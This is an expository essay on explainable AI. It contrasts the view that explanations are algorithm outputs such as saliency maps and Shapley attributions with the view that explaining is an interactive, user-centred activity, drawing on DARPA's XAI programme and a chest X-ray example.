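# Explaining AI systems as a joint activity between system and user

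## What saliency maps and feature attributions are, and why they came into dispute

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to their users. Much of its software adds something to each output, such as a heat map over an image or a list of numbers beside a prediction. Researchers disagree about whether these additions are themselves explanations, or whether explaining happens only when someone comes to understand what puzzled them.

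Suppose a clinician opens a chest X-ray, and a program displays a diagnosis of pneumonia with a high score. It also displays a heat map, a copy of the X-ray with a red patch over a shadow in the lower right lung. The clinician had already noticed that shadow. She also sees a fainter shadow near the top of the left lung, which the heat map does not highlight, and she wonders why it did not count.

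The map shows her that pixels in the lower right lung raised the score for pneumonia more than pixels elsewhere did. This is useful because if the red patch had covered a collarbone or a metal marker at the edge of the film, she would have had a reason to doubt the diagnosis. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes this as the usual argument for heat maps in medicine. Developers show them on the assumption that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong place.

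She learns almost nothing about the fainter shadow, because several different facts about the program would produce the same dark patch on the map. The program may have learned, correctly, that shadows of this kind are harmless. It may have treated the shadow as evidence against pneumonia, which a map of only positive contributions would not show. Its training images may have contained nothing similar. Or it may have scored the shadow just below the cutoff for reporting some other diagnosis. Such near misses do occur. In one of the two networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the evidence for findings that the network missed was more concentrated on the chest than the evidence for findings it rightly left unreported, a pattern they read as strong evidence below the threshold. A near miss is a reason to look at the film again, while a gap in the training images is a reason to ignore the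 program on shadows of this type, and the clinician cannot tell from the map which she is facing.

### What a classifier computes and what an attribution reports

The program in this example is a classifier, which takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. When a score passes a chosen cutoff, the program reports the finding. Developers don't write a rule for pneumonia but train the classifier on many X-rays with known labels. The training procedure compares the classifier's scores with the labels, slightly adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The classifier then uses the resulting parameters, often millions of them, to score new images.

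Anyone with access to the file can print every parameter and follow every multiplication, but no single number stands for a rib or for fluid in the lung. Each parameter helps score many different images, and its effect depends on the values of the others. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency, describes how early AI systems drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read. Such a system could print a trace of its steps as the basis for an explanation, whereas a trained network's trace would consist of arithmetic.

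A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input feature, representing how much that feature contributed to one output of a model. For example, if a bank's classifier turns down a loan application, an attribution might assign +0.10 to the applicant's income, +0.05 to her years in the same job and −0.30 to her existing debts, where positive numbers favour approval. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels or regions. Methods for producing the numbers include Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, the three that Chapagai and colleagues compared. These methods use signals inside the network or the way its output changes when the input changes.

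These methods are popular for practical reasons. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explainable computer vision, notes that most of them work on an already trained network without changing its design, and that people can understand a heat map at a glance. It also points out that a saliency map shows which pixels mattered but not what the network detected in them, so a highlighted region on a photograph of a bird might reflect the concept of a beak or merely a bright area. The red patch on the X-ray is ambiguous in the same way. The network may have responded to the texture of the shadow, its edge, or the presence of something pale in that corner of the image.

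### Local, global and one-shot explanations

A local explanation, such as the clinician's heat map, describes why the system gave one particular output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues observe in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) that users tend to want global explanations while they are learning a system and local ones once they are working with it. Their literature review did much to start the present dispute.

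Global knowledge matters because a user relies on her mental model of the system as well as the output in front of her. This model is her working idea of how the system behaves and where it succeeds or fails, and a good one lets her predict what the system will do with the next case. One of the networks studied by Chapagai and colleagues detected 42.4 per cent of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the hospital that supplied its training images, but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford with the same cutoffs. A clinician at Stanford who knew this would never be reassured when the program reported no oedema. She could not learn it from heat maps, however many she looked at, because a display that draws maps only for reported findings draws none when the program misses one.

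The clinician's heat map is also a one-shot explanation, meaning it is delivered once, is the same for every recipient, and allows no further questions. Whether an explanation is one-shot does not depend on whether it is local or global. A printed leaflet on the program's error rates would be global and one-shot. A colleague who could say why the program passed over the fainter shadow and then answer a follow-up question would be giving a local explanation that is not one-shot.

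### Two separate complaints about heat maps

Clinicians and researchers have often complained that the maps are poor. Chapagai and colleagues checked, for 520 findings at Stanford, whether the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5 per cent of findings with one network and 38.1 per cent with the other. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point hit the region 88.8 per cent of the time. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed a system for diagnosing a muscle disease and found its highlighting "very broad and generic". Five fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust.

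A saliency map that misses the diseased region may be a poor map, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, reports that a map can also mark the lesion when the classifier relies on other features. A hit rate therefore measures how well maps agree with radiologists, not how accurately they describe the network.

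Better methods might fix both faults, but they still would not answer the clinician's question. She asked about a part of the image that the map left dark, and a perfectly accurate map would have left it dark too. The complaint that divides the field starts from cases like this. It is about what an explanation is, so no improvement in computing heat maps would resolve it.

### DARPA's programme and its psychology team

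The dispute took shape inside DARPA's large Explainable AI programme. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. In its call, DARPA asked for machine-learning techniques that would produce models that were easier to explain, and for interfaces to convey the explanations. The intended end users were people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether a recommendation deserves further investigation. DARPA wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

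*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's briefing to prospective applicants, lists the questions such a user would have. The first two are "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The others concern when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how she can correct an error. A heat map addresses the first question. The clinician's worry about the fainter shadow is a version of the second, and answering the questions about success and failure requires global knowledge.

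DARPA's documents contain both views of explanation that later came into conflict. In the evaluation diagram that Gunning presented, the system gives the user an explanation and the user then makes a decision based on it, which suggests that an explanation is something the system delivers. In its call for proposals, however, DARPA wanted interfaces to include an "explanation dialog" through which the user could interact with an explanation and examine it in more detail.

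Eleven teams set out to build explainable systems, and another was assigned to work out what people need from an explanation. DARPA asked this team to summarise psychological theories of explanation for the developers, build a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be, and advise on measurement. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, places the team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, with researchers from Michigan Technological University and the company MacroCognition. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. They were psychologists and cognitive engineers, who study how workers think with their tools. Clancey had also written in the 1980s about explanation in expert systems,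 which were rule-based programs.

The 2019 review came out of this assignment. The team completed a first version in February 2018 and a year later issued a longer one, with nearly 200 more references and a new section on experiments in which people used AI systems. The review draws on philosophy of science, psychology, linguistics, research on teamwork and the history of AI to examine what makes a good explanation.

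Gunning and Aha describe the team's work under the heading "Naturalistic Decision-Making Foundations of XAI". Salas and Klein describe naturalistic decision making as the effort to understand and improve decisions in field settings. Its researchers study complex tasks in the situations where people actually meet them, rather than reducing the tasks to variables they can examine at leisure. A laboratory psychologist might show volunteers a hundred heat maps and count how often they guess the classifier's label, while a naturalistic researcher would more likely sit in the radiology department and note when somebody asks why the program did something, and what happens next.

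Members of the team later used this approach to study explaining itself. *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) draws on archival records of 73 cases of explaining and focuses mainly on complex systems and technologies. It presents one model of how people account for a device's surprising behaviour and another of how they convey the way a device works. Such records can reveal what people do when they explain, including things no experimenter would have thought to vary, but measuring how much one format improves a user's decisions compared with another takes a controlled comparison.

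### The disputed question

In the talk *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, Hoffman (2019) summarized the issue on a slide as "Explaining as an Interactive Process vs. Explanations as Statements". The question is whether someone can make an explanation before anyone receives it.

Ordinary usage does not settle whether an explanation is a product, such as a heat map, or a process involving the user. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, notes that several research traditions treat it as both. The disagreement still matters because it affects what developers test and build. For *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a system that ranks chest X-rays by urgency, a radiologist graded 116 heat maps on a five-point scale, giving a five if the hotspot sat precisely on the disease and a one if it sat on unrelated anatomy or hardware.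 This is a sensible test if the quality of an explanation belongs to the map. If it depends on what a particular user was trying to find out, the grades cover only the material for an explanation, and the developers would also have to watch clinicians using the maps on cases that puzzled them. They might also spend less effort on sharpening the hotspot and more on letting the clinician point at a fainter shadow and ask about it.

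There are three views of what counts as an explanation. On the output view, it is an account of how a model arrived at its result, which a developer can produce and check without a user. On the naturalistic view, which Mueller and colleagues defend, material becomes an explanation only when it produces understanding in a particular person, given what that person knows and is trying to do. On the conversational view, which draws on work such as Hilton's *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), the system and the user build the explanation together, each responding to what the other asks and already knows.

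## The view that an explanation is an output of the algorithm

The output view starts from the fact that a model's computation does not depend on who reads the result. The pneumonia program would have done the same arithmetic on the clinician's X-ray if a lawyer had read the score, or if no one had. If an explanation is an account of how the model arrived at its result, then whether it is right depends on what the model did, not on the reader's training or curiosity.

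Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a strong form of this idea in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that performs well on new cases must have learned some real structure from its training data, and that its internal steps already amount to an explanation of its outputs, though nobody can read it yet. In their view, the researcher's job is to extract that explanation. They want ontic explanations, which refer to things that exist in the system, rather than epistemic ones, which make the system easier to understand or predict and may use convenient fictions.

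This gives Ayonrinde and Jaburi a strict standard of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Suppose one program multiplies a number by four by doubling it twice, and another adds up four copies of it. The explanation "It doubles twice" predicts the outputs of both programs perfectly, so it has what they call behavioural faithfulness to both. But it has explanatory faithfulness only to the first, because its steps match only that program's steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also measures faithfulness against the model, by how much correction an explanation needs to match the model's behaviour. One reason it gives is that scoring explanations in human terms would require subjective judgement.

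Another argument for this view is practical, since outputs can be stored and checked later. A hospital can keep a heat map with the diagnosis it accompanied. If the patient later turns out to have had a tumour, an investigator can recompute the map, compare it with maps from other cases and check it against the network. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether the clinician felt that the map explained the diagnosis. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, complain that the usual test of whether a model is explainable is "we know it when we see it", which no regulator can audit. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, propose making correctness part of the definition of an explanation, partly to help with certification. They also describe explaining as a social process in which information passes both ways, so one can want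 checkable outputs without believing that explaining consists only of producing them.

### Separating the finding from its presentation

A radiologist and a software engineer need different things from the same program. Defenders of the output view can reply that the developer should establish once what the model did, and then present it differently to each audience.

Merry and colleagues show how this could work by splitting an explanation into a hypothesis about what some part of a model does and the evidence for it. They compare the hypothesis to telling a patient that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate. The patient can understand this without reading the clinical trials, which a pharmacologist can still check in their original form.

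By this standard a heat map is not yet an explanation, because it makes no claim about how the model behaves. It could serve as evidence for such a claim, for example "this network scores pneumonia from the lung fields and ignores the metal marker", which a developer could test by removing markers from a few hundred films. Merry and colleagues point out that an explanation can be complete and valid even if the model it explains is wrong about the world.

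Zhong describes the separation between finding and presentation in more detail. In his framework, a program first collects evidence about the data, the model and its outputs, and records each claim's source, assumptions and limits. A separate step then selects and words the claims for a particular audience, without adding new ones. For a given question and context, the evidence stays fixed and the audience affects only the second step. If the clinician's map had come with such a record, she might have learned that it showed only evidence for pneumonia, and that she should not read anything into the dark patch over the fainter shadow. If she then asked about that shadow, her question would start a new round of analysis.

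A developer can also build a second, simpler model for people to question. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping such a model alongside the main model, comparing their predictions over a stated range of cases, deciding in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, and disclosing where the simpler model is unreliable.

All of these proposals can allow for differences between readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do with it. A rough account is enough for someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but someone who must guarantee its safety needs a precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still hold that once someone has fixed the question and the level of detail, whether the answer is true depends only on the model. This position is easier to defend than the idea that a single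 heat map suits everyone.

### How programs compute attributions

The simplest saliency map uses a gradient, the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. The program takes the score S for one label, say pneumonia, and works backwards through the network to find the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ. If the derivative is large, slightly brightening that pixel would noticeably change the score. The program then colours each pixel by the size of its derivative, sometimes with different colours for positive and negative ones.

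A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can mislead when the score has levelled off. If a shadow is already so dark that darkening it further makes no difference to the score, its gradient is near zero even though the diagnosis depends on it. Integrated gradients, a later method, addresses this by moving in small steps from a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image, to the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values.

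Grad-CAM, which produced the chest X-ray maps that Chapagai and colleagues scored against radiologists' outlines, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds coarse grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight for it, adds the weighted grids together, and replaces every negative total with zero (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). This last step removes evidence against a diagnosis from the map. The clinician saw a broad red patch rather than the outline of a shadow because the grids are coarse.

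Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that erases or covers regions of the image and records how the decision changes. A region matters if covering it makes a large difference. The method is easy to understand, but it can miss redundant regions. If either of two shadows would be enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia, covering one at a time doesn't change the decision, so the map highlights neither.

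LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. For a rejected loan application, LIME would generate many slightly altered copies of the application, ask the bank's classifier to score each, and give more weight to the copies closest to the original. It would then look for the linear formula that best reproduces those scores:

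g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the features of an altered copy, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the attribution. LIME keeps the formula short by allowing only a few nonzero weights. It draws the copies at random, so a second run can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

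The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who ran it up. Applied to a model, it divides the difference between two scores among the features. For a model f with two features, an input x = (x₁, x₂) and a baseline b = (b₁, b₂), the attribution to the first feature is

φ₁ = ½[(f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂)) + (f(x₁, x₂) − f(b₁, x₂))]

The first bracket is the change in score when the first feature moves from its baseline value to its real one while the second stays at its baseline. The second bracket is the change from the same move when the second feature already has its real value. The features can be switched on in two orders, and the ½ averages the changes from both.

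In a hypothetical loan decision, the applicant has a good income and heavy debts, and the baseline is an applicant who is typical in both respects. The classifier gives the typical applicant 0.60, someone with the good income and typical debts 0.75, someone with a typical income and the heavy debts 0.35, and the real applicant 0.40. Her income adds 0.15 if it is introduced before her debts and 0.05 if it is introduced after them, so φ₁, the average, is +0.10. Her debts change the score by −0.25 if they are introduced first and by −0.35 if they are introduced second, so φ₂ is −0.30. The two values sum to −0.20, which is the whole drop from 0.60 to 0.40.

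With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. It requires the model's score for every subset of features, which means over a million scores for 20 features, so programs usually estimate the values. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is the best-known family of such programs.

Supporters justify the formula with axioms, properties that any fair division of credit ought to have. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the four classic ones:

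- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline, as +0.10 and −0.30 do above.
- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features get equal credit if the model treats them interchangeably and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two simpler models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

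If each feature is either present or absent, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four requirements. This is a strong argument for the output view, because the explanation method follows from stated requirements rather than from people's preferences among heat maps.

The argument has gaps, however. When features can take a continuous range of values, as incomes and pixels do, Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many rules satisfy the four axioms. They get uniqueness back by adding two more. One requires that a change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions alone. The other requires that, if raising a feature can never lower the score, raising its value in the input never lowers its attribution. (A different extra axiom selects integrated gradients instead.)

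They also reject Lundberg and Lee's claim that three properties are enough to single out Shapley values: local accuracy (another name for efficiency), missingness (an absent feature gets no credit) and consistency (a feature's credit does not fall when a change to the model raises its contribution or leaves it the same). Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three features together. If a rule always switches the features on in the same order, the product stays near zero until the third is on, so the third gets almost all the credit. This rule is plainly unfair, yet it has all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also claims uniqueness from properties with these names, but the fixed-order rule satisfies them as Lundberg and Lee worded them. Anyone relying on such a theorem should check that it assumes symmetry.

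A worse problem appears when a program fills in missing features by averaging over similar records in the training data, one of several substitutes for a fixed baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features, seven of which it ignored. Shapley values calculated by averaging still gave those seven credit, because the averages mix correlations in the data with the model's behaviour. Shapley values calculated with a fixed baseline gave them none. An auditor who used the averaging method to check that a lender's model ignored applicants' sex could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

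Even a correct Shapley value discards information. The applicant's income added 0.15 to the classifier's output when combined with typical debts but only 0.05 when combined with heavy ones. The attribution is the average, 0.10, which matches neither comparison. Merry and colleagues insist that how the parts of a model combine needs its own explanation. They would count +0.10 as evidence about the classifier and ask for a further claim, perhaps that heavy debts cancel most of the benefit of a good income.

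### Testing faithfulness without users

A deletion test checks a map against the model's behaviour. The tester ranks the pixels by importance according to the map, blanks out the top few per cent, runs the classifier again, and repeats until the image is empty. If the map is faithful, the classifier's score should drop sharply early on, much sooner than when the tester deletes pixels at random. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), for example, plots a classifier's output against the share of the image removed.

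A known weakness of deletion tests is that the model's score may fall because the altered image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. A chest X-ray with black squares in it, for example, resembles nothing in the training data. Zhong notes the same difficulty for attribution methods that alter the input, since their evidence is unreliable if the model's scores for altered inputs are unreliable. Deletion tests also favor occlusion maps, because the method and the test do almost the same thing.

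In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by scrambling the network's weights, instead of altering the image, and checking whether the map changed. If the map stays the same, it cannot have reflected what the network learned.

They ran this test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers block by block, starting from the layers nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation (whether the two maps order the pixels alike) and two measures of visual similarity.

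In a second test they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a three might be labelled seven, and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess the labels of new images. A map that depends on the relation between images and labels should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

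Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps had been popular because they look crisp, but they stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues destroyed. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that traces outlines without using a trained model.

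With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, were scrambled almost as soon as the randomising began. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. In a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit survives even if random numbers replace the gradient. A person judging the map by eye would see the digit highlighted and approve the explanation.

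The results also depended on the measure used. On one visual measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues presented their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### What later researchers made of the tests

The weight test became routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes them alongside other standard measures. Developers now run the weight test on their own methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that their maps change substantially when the weights change. *Investigating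 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, which fits the failure of guided backpropagation, a method that modifies them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised the most serious doubt by showing that the weight test's result depends on the images. One likely reason is that a photograph of a single bird gives any network, trained or random, only one obvious thing to respond to, so similar maps might be correct for both. The study therefore used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, with maps that highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from those of an untrained network.

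This limits what a single test can establish, though it doesn't fully vindicate guided backpropagation, which still produced the same picture for a working Inception v3 and one with randomized weights. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a map for debugging on images like those tested, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it represents them correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that the correct map is usually unknown.

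### A fault in the map and an objection to maps

Developers who hold the output view can still recognise these problems, and often repair them, without asking users what they understood. Researchers found that guided backpropagation did not depend on the model's weights, and developers can use plain gradients instead. Sundararajan and Najmi found that one version of the Shapley value credited unused features, and proposed another that does not. If LIME's weights vary between runs, a developer can draw more samples.

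The naturalistic objection is that even a perfectly faithful account of a system is only a candidate explanation, because it may not help a given person understand the system. Mueller and colleagues distinguish measures of an explanation that need no user, such as fidelity, from measures that require a person trying to understand a system or get something done. They complain that most explainable-AI systems deliver one generic explanation, after which the system is assumed to be explainable.

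## The naturalistic view: explaining is an activity shaped by the user's goals

Mueller and colleagues use the term "candidate explanation" for anything offered as an explanation, such as a heat map, a sentence or a diagram. In their view, whether it explains anything to a particular person depends jointly on the material, the person's knowledge and beliefs, the situation and its immediate demands, and the person's goals.

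In the chest X-ray example, the heat map did not explain to the clinician why the program passed over the fainter shadow in the left lung. Changing the four conditions one at a time shows how each could alter that result.

Suppose that only the material changes, while the clinician's question and her prior knowledge of the program stay the same. Next to the map, the program now prints the film's score for a lung nodule, 0.46, with a note that most of the score comes from the fainter shadow and that the cutoff for reporting a nodule is 0.50. The clinician now understands that the program came close to reporting the shadow as a nodule, and she looks at the film again.

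The original map could also make sense to her if she knew more about the program. If she had learned at a training session that the developers trained it on very few films with shadows near the top of the lung, she would realize that it probably never learned to respond to such shadows, and she would judge this one for herself. But if she falsely believed that a dark area means the program checked the spot and found it healthy, the same map would reassure her, possibly wrongly.

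Whether something works as an explanation also depends on the situation. Suppose that instead of the map, the clinician had a six-page record of the evidence behind each score, which could answer her question but takes time to read. On a quiet afternoon, she would read it and find the near miss on page four. In an emergency department, with a patient struggling to breathe and minutes to choose a treatment, she would have the same question but no time to read the record, so it would explain nothing to her.

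Finally, the map, room and clinician could be the same as in the original example, with only her goal changed. She now wants to check that the program did not base its diagnosis on the metal marker at the edge of the film, and is no longer wondering about the fainter shadow. The red patch lies over the lung and the marker is dark, so the map now gives her what she needs.

*Sensible AI* (2022) describes a clinician whose goal is to be able to tell her patient why she did or did not follow a program's diagnosis. The supplier gives her a bar chart of the features that mattered for this patient, an overview of the features that usually matter, and a way to ask what the program would do if the features were different. *Sensible AI* then asks whether these tools are enough. If Mueller and colleagues are right, nobody can answer that by inspecting the display, because a chart that satisfies the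 clinician may be useless for talking to the patient.

The four conditions have some odd consequences, which Mueller and colleagues accept. A description can be an explanation even if nobody meant it as one. For example, the clinician could read a notice that the hospital replaced its X-ray machine on Monday and understand why the program's scores have looked strange all week. Conversely, a mathematically simple model can explain very little. A formula that adds up weighted features is about as simple as a model gets, but if it has hundreds of features, few people will learn much from reading the weights.

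The psychological evidence for this account is uneven. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation. They also warn that psychology has no comprehensive theory of explanation, only a list of hypotheses, and that researchers tested most of these on college students with simplified problems or on schoolchildren. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who built software for DARPA's programme, provide some support. The first lesson they list from that work is that explanations "need to be highly tailored to their scenario".

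### Triggers

A trigger is the event or question, often a surprise, that makes a person want an explanation. Mueller and colleagues list ten such questions and match each with what the user needs to understand and what she hopes to accomplish. Seven appear below, each with Mueller and colleagues' stated use for the answer and a version the clinician might ask.

| Trigger | What the answer is for | The clinician's version |
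|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | A feeling of satisfaction | How does the program get from a film to a score? |
| What did it just do? | A feeling of sufficiency | Which part of this film raised the score for pneumonia? |
| What will it do next? | Trust and reliance | Will it catch the same disease on tomorrow's films? |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Control | How do I overrule it, and whom do I tell? |
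| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Adapting, or finding a way round | For which patients should I ignore it? |
| What would it have done if x was different? | Curiosity, trust and reliance | Would the score drop if the patient had no chest drain? |
| Why didn't it do z? | Curiosity, trust and reliance | Why didn't it report the fainter shadow? |

A heat map addresses the second question and may hint at some of the others. The last question is contrastive, meaning it asks "why this rather than that?" Mueller and colleagues argue that such a question can be easier to answer than giving a full account of the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between two cases. The program could report to the clinician that one shadow cleared its cutoff and the other did not, leaving out almost everything about how it scores films.

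A complete explanation would answer every question on the list, but a user usually has only one or two in mind. Mueller and colleagues suggest giving the minimum information the user needs. That need also changes over time. Their later *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* cites a 2020 study by Alam in which local explanations improved people's immediate satisfaction with a system's decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system. The paper adds that few researchers have compared the two.

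If triggers matter this much, a heat map beside every diagnosis is often unnecessary. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues make this point in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), which restates the team's position as twelve principles. Many early systems permanently displayed reasons on part of the screen, such as a list of key features or a saliency map. On most films the clinician agrees with the program and has no question, so the map takes up space without helping her. Hoffman and colleagues leave open whether a permanent display harms performance. They also expand the list of triggers to fourteen, adding questions about what the tool cannot do, how it will help the user do a better job, what to do if she distrusts it and how she can repair it.

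A trigger depends on the user noticing something, so this part of the argument doesn't cover errors that surprise nobody, which include some of the worst. The network at Stanford, for example, nearly always missed oedema. If the clinician also missed the fluid, she would have had no question to ask, and a system that explained only on request would have given no explanation. Hoffman and colleagues hope for systems that anticipate when a user will be surprised, but such systems would not help a user who should be surprised and isn't.

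Training is a better remedy. Mueller and colleagues recommend giving users experience of cases that show how a system works and how it does not, so that they learn its competence envelope, the range of cases it handles well. The clinician would learn to check for fluid herself if she spent an hour looking at films with oedema that the program had passed as clear. This training fits the naturalistic view because it still addresses what a particular user needs, but it means that her questions cannot be the only guide to those needs.

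### Explaining as exploration

Because the effect on the user matters so much, Mueller and colleagues suggest speaking of "explaining" rather than "explanations", and treating it as active exploration. They draw on an idea from the philosophy of science, that an explanation guides further inquiry. When the clinician learns that the fainter shadow was a near miss, she is likely to wonder how often near misses turn out to be tumours, and then whether the cutoff for nodules is too high. The first answer is useful partly because it leads her to these questions.

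They describe two tools that would support this. The first is adjustable replay, in which the user returns the system to an earlier state, changes something, such as removing a feature or altering a weight, and runs a case again. The second is an untrained clone of the system, which the user trains on different data to see how it then treats chosen cases. A developer could use a clone to find out whether the program would report faint shadows near the top of the lung if its training films had included more of them. A busy clinician could not train a clone, but she might manage a simple form of replay by covering part of the film and watching the score.

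The proposal draws on research on self-explanation, in which a person makes sense of material by explaining it to herself. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by Chi and others in which learners understood material better when prompted to explain it to themselves. They also cite evidence that an explanation can impair learning if it does not encourage the learner to look for patterns. Hoffman and colleagues claim in their twelve principles that all explanation involves self-explanation. Even a user who is given a complete explanation has to connect it with what she already believes.

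Experimenters rely on users to work things out for themselves more than they acknowledge. Mueller and colleagues found that most studies of explainable systems gave participants reasons for individual outputs and left them to piece together how the system worked in general. A participant may therefore have done well because of her own effort as much as the display. Mueller and colleagues also admit that exploring one case after another does not always lead to a general understanding. A clinician could cover and uncover shadows for hours and still not discover that the program rarely detects oedema at her hospital.

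The system would have to adapt too. Mueller and colleagues call explaining "co-adaptive", and criticise some early tutoring and explanation systems for assuming that only the human had to learn. When people explain things to each other, each forms an idea of what the other thinks, including what the other thinks about them. In his 2019 slides, Hoffman therefore asks for a system with a good model of its user's knowledge, experience, goals and context. Such a system would record that the clinician already knows its maps leave out evidence against a diagnosis, and would stop repeating the warning. She would learn which of her questions it can handle.

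Hoffman and colleagues recognize that this is difficult for software, and they suggest modest first steps, such as not repeating an explanation the user has already learned unless something important has changed. Theories of conversation bear on how much more a machine would have to do.

### The moving target problem

Some systems keep learning after people start using them. A clinician might learn that the program misses oedema, and the developer might later retrain it on films from her hospital. What she learned was correct at the time, but it would now lead her to distrust a program that has improved. Mueller and colleagues call this the moving target problem. They conclude that an explanation has to cover how a system changes as well as how it works, and they count this as another reason to treat explaining as continuous. They think exploratory debugging, in which users look for a system's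 mistakes and correct them, has perhaps the greatest potential here. Hoffman and colleagues add that users will want to know how new data affect the system's decisions, and whether those decisions are still sound if the new data are unsound.

A defender of the output view could answer that this calls for better record-keeping. The developer could keep the stored explanations accurate by putting a version number on each one, computing it again after every update and withdrawing the old one. But the clinician's mental model would still be out of date unless somebody told her how the program had changed.

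The argument applies less directly to a system that stays the same after its release, as many do. Even then, its competence envelope can shift when its surroundings change. A correct account of how well the network detected oedema at the first hospital would have badly misled a user at Stanford, although nobody had altered the program.

### Sensemaking and the Data/Frame model

Mueller and colleagues looked for psychological models of explanation that fit this view, and preferred the Data/Frame model, which Klein and other researchers developed from studies of experts. It describes sensemaking, the effort to understand a complicated situation. A frame is a person's first working account of what is going on. It shapes what she expects, and so what she counts as an anomaly. She looks for evidence for and against the frame, then keeps, adjusts or discards it.

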